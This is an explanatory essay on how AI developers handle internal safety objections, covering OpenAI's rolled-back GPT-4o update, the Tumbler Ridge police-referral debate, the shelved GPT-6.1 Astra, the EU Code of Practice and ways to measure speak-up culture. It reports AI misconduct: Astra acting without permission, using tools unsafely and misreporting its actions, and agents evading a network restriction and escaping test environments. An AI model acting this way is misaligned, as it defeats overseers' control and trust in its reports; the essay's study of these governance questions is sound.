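OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers had to justify a delay, whereas the company could have asked whether it understood the odd behaviour well enough to launch. On the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison commented that its biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' vibe checks (Willison, 2025). OpenAI does not say who made the decision, only that "we decided to launch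 the model".

The testers' warning may not have contributed to the rollback either. OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The internal signals might have included the testers' views, but by then many users were complaining.

Besides its promise that behaviour problems could stop a release, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and accept qualitative evidence as grounds for blocking one. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. As written, these commitments give the testers' judgement much more weight. But OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval, or what would happen if that person disagreed with the testers.

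### The Tumbler Ridge debate

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the account for human review. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. Leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

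The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother, her half-brother and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

The newspaper's account of the debate comes from unnamed people, but OpenAI confirmed that it had considered telling the police. A spokeswoman said the activity hadn't met the company's criterion of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote the same to Canada's AI minister, adding that the company had based this judgment on what it could see at the time.

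Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal attributes it to leaders, but Fortune (2026), in its summary of the Journal's story, seems to attribute it to the dozen employees. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*).

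Students and teachers who were at the school make a more serious allegation in lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff. In one complaint, the plaintiffs attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, who runs that team, or someone under him, and allege that Altman ratified it. But they make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand.

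Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department, who handle referrals, report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any part. His reply does not establish who made the decision on this referral.

If The Wall Street Journal is right, the objection reached the company's leaders, who rejected it because the account did not meet the threshold for referral. That threshold had an obvious weakness, since somebody can plan an attack without telling a chatbot where and when. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible for this reason, and that it would refer the June account if it were discovered today. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised the Canadian police a direct contact.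 Because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, it promised to improve its detection of banned users who return.

The staff who wanted to call the police may have helped bring about the new criteria, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention them. She says OpenAI began working with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of the revision apparently started before the shooting. It might have helped if leaders had been required in June to explain in writing why the account fell short. The reviewers could then have pointed out that the criteria missed people who kept their plans to themselves.

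Hindsight makes it easy to judge the leaders too harshly. OpenAI points out that people also talk about violence in fiction, or because they are afraid or angry. Suppose that 1,000 accounts a year alarm the reviewers and that two of those users will go on to attack somebody. If the company referred all 1,000, the police would investigate 998 people who were not going to hurt anyone. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of unnecessary police involvement. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns, so another report might not have prevented the attack. Altman nevertheless apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police.

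Canada's government had no part in the decision and could only react to it. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked Altman to have OpenAI reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

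In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, although The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them. One improvement was that the model gave up less often on difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles while keeping it within its limits (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

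These accounts rely heavily on one newspaper story and on Jain. They describe what OpenAI's researchers found, but they don't mention any employee who argued against the release or any leader who wanted to go ahead, and they don't name whoever made the decision. The public record therefore doesn't show that staff discussion mattered. It may have mattered earlier, since people had to choose the evaluations and decide which results would be unacceptable.

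The case suggests that evidence of deception can now stop a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but 17 months later it gave deception as one of its main reasons for shelving a model. OpenAI also says it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block models like GPT-6.1 Astra before its own staff use them. It seems to have kept part of the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would hold back a model with excellent scores because a few testers felt uneasy, since Astra's scores were poor.

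OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and days before the announcement it had halted work involving tools on its most capable models after another agent got around a network restriction. Even leaders who cared only about the company's reputation might have hesitated to release an agent that ignored its limits. But shelving the model was probably expensive, and OpenAI had to confirm the decision the day before its annual developer conference. It now plans to find out what made the model worse and use the work in later versions of GPT-6.

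### The case for leaving the decision with leaders

In all three AI cases the company kept the final decision, and there are good reasons for its leaders to make it. One is that staff often disagree. Only some of the dozen employees who discussed Van Rootselaar's account wanted to call the police, so leaders who listened to staff would still have had to choose whose advice to follow.

Leaders can also weigh considerations that individual teams don't see, such as legal advice and the needs of other customers. They are held responsible for the result too, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Altman rather than the reviewers.

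Some safety decisions also need to be made too quickly for a staff vote. In September, OpenAI's monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise the alarm about an agent that had got around a network restriction, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint.

If many people can each block a launch, they will block some safe launches by mistake. Suppose 20 people each have a veto, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe launch. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). People with vetoes would soon come under pressure not to use them.

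This is a good argument for letting leaders decide, but it does little to justify letting them decide without giving reasons. A leader who knows something that the tester doesn't can usually tell her. Leaders may also know less than the argument assumes, as the officials who approved the Challenger launch did. It is also hard to hold leaders accountable for a decision if outsiders have to go to court to learn who made it.

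Leaders also have a conflict of interest. A delay costs their company money, while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on other people. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people who examine AI companies' safety systems are the same people who profit from them. He wants companies to be legally required to report violent threats. Something similar seems reasonable for releases that could cause severe and irreversible harm. Leaders could still make most decisions, but someone who doesn't depend on them could block such a release.

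### When internal discussion fails

An employee who has lost the argument can file a formal report. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a revised version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which covers concerns about AI safety as well as laws and company rules. Staff can go to their manager, human resources, compliance or legal, or use an anonymous line that has been open day and night since April 2024. OpenAI prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also deals with retaliation.)

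The policy works best for breaches of rules. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations of law or policy, and that certain issues may also go to the board's audit committee. But the fictional tester thinks a launch is unwise and has no violation to report. OpenAI's summary of the policy doesn't say who would answer her or whether the launch would be delayed.

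In the June 2024 open letter known as "Right to Warn", OpenAI and Google DeepMind insiders argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments. OpenAI's current policy, as the company summarizes it, meets some of them.

| What the signatories asked for | What OpenAI now offers |
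|---|---|
| No ban on criticising the company over risks, and no loss of earned equity for doing so | It prohibits retaliation for raising concerns, and it dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024 |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous company line, possible referral to a board committee, and a right to report to agencies |
| A culture of open criticism, in public as well, that protects trade secrets | It endorses "rigorous debate", but the summary includes no promise about public criticism |
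| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information on risks after other routes have failed | Revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, except in legally protected disclosures |

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee could honestly believe that the other routes had failed when leaders had only disagreed with him, and what he published might help a hostile government. But if companies refuse the request entirely, they alone decide whether the public ever learns of some dangers. An independent body with the expertise to judge secret evidence would be a reasonable compromise, and the signatories had asked for one.

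Public warnings reach people with power. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the New York Times story about the OpenAI insiders in a letter to Altman about safety at the company. Such attention usually comes too late to affect the launch that prompted the warning, though it may affect the next one.

The staff who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 wanted a particular decision, a mechanism for slowing AI development, whereas the signatories in 2024 had mostly wanted the freedom to speak. A letter signed across companies suits that request, because a leader who is afraid of falling behind can refuse his own staff more easily than staff from across the industry.

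The Free Press Journal reports that in September Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies to slow down and that Altman backed the idea. The letter may have helped by showing leaders that their staff would support them. But several AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer, and those incidents alone might have changed the leaders' minds.

Employees can also resign, as Jan Leike, Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon did. Resigning makes an objection more credible, because the person usually gives something up, and it lets them speak more freely, but it also means they have no part in the company's next decision. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics just when it needs them. Dario Amodei gained more influence by leaving OpenAI,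 because he went on to co-found and run a rival (Fortune, 2025), but very few people who resign will run an AI company.

Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign the Challenger recommendation, stayed at Thiokol and told the commission what had happened. The company demoted him. Edward Markey, then a congressman and now the senator who complained about Google's AI Principles, proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of McDonald. The company then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joint.

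## How to tell whether the discussion works

Leaders can't judge internal discussion by how much of it there is. Thiokol's engineers argued hard on the evening before Challenger flew, and OpenAI's testers reported that the GPT-4o update felt "off", but both launches went ahead. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because staff may have no worries or may be keeping them to themselves. The European Union has published a list of signs to look for, and outside researchers have started to grade developers' written promises.

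### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to deal with "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that describes one way to comply. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it.

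The measure includes seven examples of indicators. At the fictional company that wants to give its companion chatbot a memory, they might look like this:

| Example in the Code | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the safety framework to staff | The chief executive tells an all-hands meeting which test results would stop a release |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | The tester disputes the launch date in a channel that the head of product reads |
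| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | The people who run the safety tests get the same bonus if the launch slips |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Most staff can say where they would report a dangerous test result |
| Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | Somebody investigates the tester's report and tells her what will change |
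| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | Staff receive the policy each January and can read it on the public website |
| The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe | The tester writes to the regulator and keeps her job, her duties and her good reviews |

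These are examples rather than pass-or-fail tests. Measure 8.3 joins them with "and/or" and sets no target for the survey and no minimum number of reports. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, is stricter. A company normally satisfies it by doing four specified things, including having an executive who does not run research or products monitor how the company manages risk. Measure 8.3 doesn't specify what would normally be enough, so a company could claim a healthy risk culture based on a speech and an annual email, though the regulator might not accept the claim.

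The example about retaliation covers only people who inform the authorities, so it would not help the tester if the head of product punished her for objecting in a meeting. Measure 8.3 is also limited to systemic risk, so it might not cover a chatbot that lonely users find hard to leave, although the Code includes public mental health among the risks developers should consider.

### What the Commission can enforce

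The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta was not on the list; it still has to obey the AI Act but must show in some other way that it does.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents said that in extreme cases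 the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release, and the other covered training data and copyright. The Mondaq article mentions no question about risk culture.

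The Commission is unlikely to recall a model because its developer's staff are afraid to speak. But the AI Office could raise the subject when it investigates an incident, because signatories have agreed to keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and to provide evidence that they follow the Code. It could ask for the results of a staff survey, for example. A company that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, which makes its answer more credible than a blog post.

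Staff can also report concerns directly to the regulator. The experts who led the drafting of the text warned of gaps in the legal protection of whistleblowers, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets. The Commission now has a whistleblower tool that keeps submissions confidential, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If employees use it, the AI Office can check what their companies report against those submissions.

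### Grades for written frameworks

Outsiders have so far had to rely mostly on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for covering it moderately well, and 100% for covering it in an exemplary way. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

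One criterion was tone from the top, meaning what leaders say and do that shows staff how much risk matters. Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. A score of 50% is easy to get. xAI got it partly for naming some dangers of advanced AI and partly for a statement any company could make, that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models".

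Scores for speak-up culture varied more. Anthropic and G42 got 90%, Microsoft and xAI got 75%, OpenAI got 25%, and most of the others got 10% or less. Under Anthropic's framework, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. The company promised to protect people who reported breaches. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, a problem it had admitted to in 2024.

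OpenAI's low score shows that grades depend heavily on which documents the graders read. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks and marked OpenAI down because its framework contained no promise not to retaliate. OpenAI makes that promise in its separate policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group whose AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks, singled out OpenAI in July 2025 as the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The same company can therefore look weak on speaking up in one assessment and strong in another, and neither shows whether an OpenAI engineer would dare to use the policy.

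Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which did so well on speaking up. They graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

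Staff surveys could show whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns, which the documents can't, but none of the large AI developers seems to have published such a survey. xAI writes in its framework that it may survey employees, but about future developments in AI. Petitions are a poor substitute because they count only the people willing to sign. 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter on slowing AI development, and nobody knows how many others agreed with them.

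### Why the obvious measures mislead

Reports are the easiest thing to count, but the count can be misleading. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson, whose later work defined psychological safety, compared eight units in two hospitals, using data on medication errors and a staff survey about leadership and teamwork. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then studied how openly each unit discussed mistakes. The units he found more open tended to have more detected errors.

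Edmondson concluded that staff in the well-led units were probably more willing to reveal their mistakes. She could not prove this, because eight units is a very small sample and nobody knew how many errors had actually occurred. But her explanation is plausible, and a hospital that rewarded the units with the fewest reported errors might have rewarded those where staff were most afraid to report them.

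The same problem arises with concerns about AI, where a fall in reports can mean that there are fewer problems or that staff are less willing to speak up. Suppose a company receives 18 serious concerns one year and nine the next. If 40 people had a concern in the first year and 20 in the second, 45% of them spoke up each year, and the company probably has fewer problems. If 40 people had a concern in both years, the share who spoke up fell from 45% to 22.5%.

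It could find out which by asking staff, but it has to ask whether they raised the concerns they had, not just whether they feel free to speak up. Suppose that in the first year all 500 answer an anonymous survey, and 90% say they feel free to speak up. The survey also asks whether they had a serious concern about a release or a customer during the year, and whether they raised it. Forty had one, and only 18 of them raised it.

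The 90% can be accurate and still hide this, because most of the people who gave that answer had never needed to raise a concern. If 440 of the 460 employees without a concern say they feel free to speak, and only 10 of the 40 with a concern do, the total is 450 of 500, or 90%, but the figure for those with a concern is 25%. The survey should also ask the 22 who kept quiet why they did, since protection from retaliation won't help those who expected nothing to change.

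Even a well-designed survey has weaknesses. If only 300 of 500 people answer, the other 200 may include the most frightened. In a team of six, a manager can often guess who wrote what, so the company should have an outsider run the survey and should not publish results for small groups. If 18 out of 40 people speak up one year and 22 out of 40 the next, leaders may announce an improvement of ten percentage points, but with so few people the change could easily be chance. A survey also can't detect a concern that nobody has formed. In a hidden profile, where the reasons to wait are scattered among colleagues, everyone may honestly answer that they have no serious concern.

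Targets make all these measures worse. A manager whose bonus depends on a score of 90% may let the team know what answer he needs. If the company instead rewards the number of reports, it will get more trivial ones.

### The objection to treating culture as a tool

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that a company can install a safety culture. They compare AI development with disasters such as Chernobyl and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers treat culture like an operating system. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and the power people have in it. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the outcome depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

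A company can have every visible part of a safety culture without being any safer, so the presence of those parts is not enough to show that discussion works. Kroll and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, and cite research on organisations that did only the minimum paperwork needed to meet requirements on sexual harassment. An AI company could similarly run an annual survey, open a hotline and appoint an official critic, and still launch every product on the planned date.

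Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether internal discussion works. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger its bond portfolio. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. An inspector with a checklist could have noted that the bank tested for the danger, found it and took action, without noting that the action was to change the model's assumptions.

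The objection is a good one, but the evidence for it is limited because Kroll and colleagues mostly chose cases that ended badly. Many companies rush their work and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster, so these cases can't show how much each habit adds to the risk. Kroll and colleagues also accept that some team training can substantially improve safety, for instance by helping people overcome barriers of rank, so a company can change some of its habits deliberately. But it can't assume that a practice works just because it has adopted it. Kroll and colleagues themselves want researchers to test whether popular practices, such as documenting models and datasets, improve communication about risk.

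### What measurement can still do

A company can learn more by tracking individual objections than by scoring its culture. It could record how many of the 18 concerns got a reasoned answer before the release, how many changed something, and who made the decision. Perhaps 12 got an answer in time and three led to a change. There is no correct number of changes, since some objections are mistaken. But if staff raised 50 serious objections over three years and none changed anything, leaders would need to explain why.

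After an incident or a rollback, the company can also have a reviewer ask who had noticed the problem beforehand, whom they told, and where the warning stopped. A reviewer of the GPT-4o update would have found that testers had spoken up, so encouraging staff to speak would not have been enough. Such a review needs records made at the time. Kroll and colleagues point out that software teams automatically keep complete histories of their code but record haphazardly, if at all, why they changed its goals. The reviewer should also examine a few launches that went well, because staff may have kept concerns about those to themselves too and been lucky.

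Rehearsals can show, before anything goes wrong, that people are keeping concerns to themselves. In a premortem, which Kroll and colleagues recommend, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. If people raise serious doubts that they never mentioned in earlier meetings, they may have been holding back. A company could also send a made-up report through its anonymous line and time the reply, though this would test only the channel, not whether staff are willing to use it.

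These measurements will have little effect unless leaders agree beforehand how they will act on the results. Kroll and colleagues suggest a model from Site Reliability Engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Engineers and managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that should be available 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up its budget, the team delays new features. Leaders can usually override the delay, but the process deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule that every serious objection must have a written answer before a model launches, and keep a log of exceptions.

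The comparison is imperfect, as Kroll and colleagues recognise. Outages cost a company money, so its leaders have their own reasons to respect an error budget. They have less reason to respect a warning about harm that would fall mostly on other people. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators. The AI Office could apply some of that pressure by asking each signatory for the exact questions in its staff survey, how many people answered, and how many had a serious concern but never raised it.
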